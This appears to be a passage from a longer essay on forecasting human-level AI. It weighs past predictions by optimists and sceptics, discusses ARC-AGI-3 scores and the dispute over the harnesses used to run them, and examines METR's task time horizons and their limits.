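Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in January 2025 that the company was "confident we know how to build AGI". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in October 2024 that AI could surpass Nobel laureates in most fields as early as 2026, though he added that it might take much longer. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in a June 2024 essay that human-level AI by 2027 was strikingly plausible.

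1. Models have improved steadily as developers used more compute and better algorithms.
2. Both can keep growing at a similar pace for several more years.
3. The last such increase, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, took models from the level of a young child to that of a good school pupil.
4. Another increase of that size should take them to the level of an AI researcher, who can then help to find any ideas that are still missing.

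The third step compares a model with a person at one age, although models are much better than schoolchildren at some tasks and worse at others. The fourth step is the most interesting reply to the missing-insight argument. XCON could not have looked for back-propagation in 1985, whereas companies already use language models for parts of AI research. The reply depends on whether models can find ideas that a computer cannot check. They have so far succeeded mostly in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the results.

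Altman, Amodei and Aschenbrenner all gain if investors believe them. The first two run companies that need enormous sums for computing, and Aschenbrenner founded an investment fund that bets on AI. Feigenbaum was in a similar position when he urged America to answer Japan's Fifth Generation project. Some sceptics have interests too. LeCun's company, for example, needs investors who think language models are not enough. These interests are a reason to compare what people predicted with what happened, rather than rely on how sure they sounded.

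### How earlier claims turned out

In January 2022 LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that a language model would never learn some things, such as that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. He thought no text explained this, so even a "GPT-5000" would not know it. By 2023 OpenAI's models answered such questions correctly. In March 2022 Marcus published the essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", and GPT-4 came out a year later.

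LeCun can reply that describing a movement is easier than making one, and some evidence supports this. In *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, Laurente-Ticong reports a November 2026 test in which nine language models wrote code to control a simulated humanoid robot. All nine steered it through a warehouse without touching the packages. None got any laundry into a washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they placed five dishes. The robot could not grasp reliably, and it used its palms every time it successfully lifted a box onto a shelf.

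The same test is weaker evidence for LeCun's view than it first appears. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 71 out of 100, compared with 46.1 for the version OpenAI had released in September. In a separate experiment with real robot arms, a group called Robocurve let Astra adjust its speed and send several commands at once. The unchanged model then stood three bottles upright in ten out of ten attempts, up from five out of ten, and took 4 minutes instead of 16.6. A slow connection between the model and the robot may therefore explain part of what looks like missing knowledge of the physical world.

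Marcus's position is harder to test because both sides can claim the same results. Language models now write programs and send proofs to Lean, and Marcus has taken their use of such tools as support for combining networks with symbols. Others answer that the networks learned to use the tools from data, without a knowledge engineer writing the rules. Marcus did make one claim that can be tested. At the end of 2024 he bet Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, that AI would not manage eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. One of the tasks is to convert arbitrary published proofs into a form that a computer can check.

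Optimists have also made bad predictions. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because neural networks would read scans better within five years, or perhaps ten. Networks became good at reading many kinds of scan, but ten years later hospitals still employ and train radiologists. Senator's remark about MYCIN, that diagnosis is only a small part of a doctor's job, applies here too.

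Karpathy's case shows how quickly an informed opinion can become outdated. In October 2025 he said that coding agents had been little use on a project he had just finished. In January 2026 he wrote that between November and December he had gone from writing about 80 per cent of his code himself to leaving about 80 per cent to agents. This shows that one of the faults he listed was already shrinking at the time, but it does not refute his forecast of a decade, since his other complaints may still hold.

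Sceptics who named a test that language models could not pass have thus tended to be wrong, as have optimists who said which jobs would soon disappear. Epoch AI reviewed the forecasts for 2025 and largely agreed with Patel that models become impressive as fast as optimists expect but useful as slowly as sceptics expect, though it said revenue might be an exception.

### The ARC-AGI tests

François Chollet, an AI researcher, thought language models lacked the ability to solve unfamiliar problems from very little experience, and he designed a series of tests called ARC-AGI to expose this weakness. He co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests. In late 2025, the foundation's website displayed the message "New ideas still needed."

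In ARC-AGI-2, the test-taker sees a few examples of one coloured grid turning into another, infers the rule and applies it to a new grid. Ordinary people could solve every task when the test came out, but a May 2025 paper reported that the best AI systems scored 3 per cent. The best of 1,455 teams in that year's competition reached 24 per cent under a tight limit on computing costs. By July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had scored 92.5 per cent.

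ARC-AGI-3, which followed in March 2026, uses small games without instructions. A player must explore, work out the goal and the rules, and plan a way to win. Fewer actions earn a higher score. ARC Prize (2026) announced that people scored 100 per cent and the best AI systems 0.26 per cent. According to Semafor, Chollet said that any rapid improvement in the scores would be real progress towards human-level AI.

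The scores below come from three ARC Prize sources: *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and its running list, *Results*.

| Date (2026) | Model | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, standard set-up | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI's own memory features | 99.9% |
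| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% (set-up not stated) |

The two scores for GPT-6 Astra differ because of the harness, the software that passes information between the model and the game. In the standard harness, only the notes the model chooses to write carry over to later moves. The second harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent in the second harness with its predecessor's 7.8 per cent in the standard one. The fair comparison is with Astra's score in the standard harness, 62.7 per cent. The 100 per cent for GPT-6.2 probably came from the second harness, since the same list gives GPT-6 a score of 99.95.

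OpenAI started the dispute over harnesses. It reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels of one game once it could keep its reasoning, while no leading model on the official list had got past the first level. The Decoder explains that the official harness discarded this reasoning after each action. ARC Prize replied that it used the same simple setup for every company to keep the comparison fair.

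Both sides have a point. A person who forgot all his thoughts after every move would also play badly. With OpenAI's features switched on, Astra scored at least 96.7 per cent even at the lowest reasoning setting, while in the standard harness its scores ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent. Some of the ability that the test was meant to show models lacked in July 2026 was therefore missing only from the software around the model. But the models had also improved a great deal, since the score rose eightfold between GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra even under the standard rules.

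ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need far more moves than people, even in games they could finish. About 500 members of the public had played the games, and the human baseline was the median number of moves among those who completed each level. Astra beat this baseline on 96 per cent of the levels and needed about half as many moves on average. It wrote notes in its own shorthand, with coordinates, rules and planned moves, which ARC Prize calls symbolic world models. LeCun calls for world models and Marcus for symbols, but nobody had built either into Astra by hand. The notes do not prove that the network represents the game internally in the same way.

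The foundation calls the result a step change and "meaningful progress towards generalization", but says it is not claiming that Astra is human-level AI. When the test came out, it warned that even a perfect score would not prove that. The games are small, follow fixed rules and have definite endings, unlike most of what people do. According to TNW, OpenAI had concluded that Astra was human-level AI, and Mike Knoop, the foundation's other co-founder, answered that the evidence for this was lacking. Five AI companies sponsored the development of ARC-AGI-3, as ARC Prize has disclosed, though an academic panel audits its testing. The foundation's rejection of OpenAI's claim also suggests that it does not depend on pleasing its sponsors.

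Other evidence supports the foundation's caution. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, but TecStudio reports that it did no better than GPT-6 Astra on an independent index of programming ability. In *AI #197*, a weekly newsletter, thezvi judged it more intelligent than earlier models but less useful in many ways, and kept using a model from September for most of his work.

Success on one ARC test has also been a poor predictor of success on the next. In ARC Prize's list, Inkling 2 Small, a Thinking Machines model, scores 81.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. A version of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scores 78.1 per cent and 5.81 per cent. Either the newer test measures something different, or the companies with the highest scores have trained their models on similar games. Outsiders cannot easily tell which, because the companies do not publish all their training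 data.

ARC-AGI-3 is a small example of how little warning a forecaster may get. From March to May 2026, scores stayed below half a per cent, and a trend line through them would have been flat. Four months later, a model beat the typical person. The lack of warning was partly because people design such tests around tasks that current systems fail. The first scores are therefore close to zero regardless of progress in AI generally, and a percentage near zero cannot show whether a model almost succeeded.

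### Task horizons

Broader measurements have given more warning. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, proposed one in March 2025. It paid skilled people to do a range of tasks, mostly in software, timed them, and then gave the same tasks to AI models. The models nearly always managed tasks that take a person a few minutes and seldom those that take many hours. METR fitted a curve to the results to find the task length at which each model succeeds half the time, which it calls the model's 50 per cent time horizon.

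The horizon was about two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, and about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. It had doubled roughly every seven months. In January 2026 METR revised its tasks and found that the doubling time since 2024 had been closer to three months.

In the 1980s, nobody could put XCON, which configured computers, on the same scale as MYCIN, which chose antibiotics, or draw a trend line through the two. With METR's scale, a forecaster can calculate when models would reach month-long tasks. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, which is 7.4 doublings from one hour. Models would reach that length in the middle of 2029 if each doubling takes seven months, or in the second half of 2027 if each takes four.

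A large error in the starting point would not change these dates much. If real work were ten times as hard for a model as a test task of the same length, the dates would come 3.3 doublings later, or 13 to 23 months. Moravec's forecasts of computing power were robust for the same reason.

METR warns that a time horizon of one hour does not mean that a model can do everything a person does in an hour, or work unattended for an hour. The tasks have clear instructions, and a computer can score most of them. Models did worse on tasks that METR rated as messier, but improved on them at a similar pace. The people whose times METR used to measure task length were new to each task, and METR found that programmers who already knew a project could work on it 5 to 18 times faster. In another study, METR had a model attempt 18 tasks from real software projects. It passed the automatic tests on 38 per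 cent of them, but none of its work was good enough for the project to accept unchanged. By May 2026 the best models had exceeded what the tasks could measure, and METR warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable.

Half the time is also a low standard. The philosopher Toby Ord noticed in 2025 that METR's data roughly fit a simple rule, in which a model has the same chance of failing in each further minute of a task. This is LeCun's formula again, with minutes in place of tokens. If *T* is the 50 per cent horizon, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is

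2^(−*t*/*T*).

By this rule, a model with a horizon of 16 hours succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about five hours, and 99 per cent of the time on tasks of 14 minutes. LeCun was right that errors accumulate, but the chance of a fatal error has kept falling, and the formula sets no lower limit on it. Nobody has tested the rule well at 99 per cent, because that would take very many tasks without faults.

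### Could the trend be another first step?

Hubert Dreyfus, who criticised the optimism about AI in the 1960s, liked his brother Stuart's analogy of a monkey climbing a tree, which could claim to be making progress towards the moon. Each branch brings the monkey closer, and its record of improvement would look excellent until it reached the top.

Unlike the early successes, METR's trend has continued as the tasks got longer. SHRDLU worked in its world of blocks, but its methods failed almost as soon as anyone tried them elsewhere. The time horizon grew about 1,800-fold between 2019 and early 2025, which is nearly eleven doublings, and the combinatorial explosion could have stopped it at any of them. Ignoring such a trend can also lead to mistakes. Epoch AI examined why forecasters had underestimated AI's progress in computer-security contests in 2025 and found that some had reasoned from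 how hard the tasks looked instead of extending the existing scores.

The trend could still mislead in the way Dreyfus feared if human-level AI needs an ability that does not affect the score. Epoch AI makes a similar point about another of METR's tests, RE-Bench. RE-Bench's machine-learning problems are tidy and give quick feedback, while real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many jobs at once. A model could therefore master the test without being able to take over the research.

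Sutton and Karpathy both think today's models lack the ability to learn on the job. METR's time horizon doesn't measure this ability, because METR compares models with people who are also new to the task, while an employer mostly cares how well someone works after a year in the post. The horizon could therefore keep doubling even if models made no progress in learning on the job. ARC-AGI-3 does measure learning, but only within one short game.

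Testing whether a model gets better at a job over three months would take three months, but OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra after eleven weeks.
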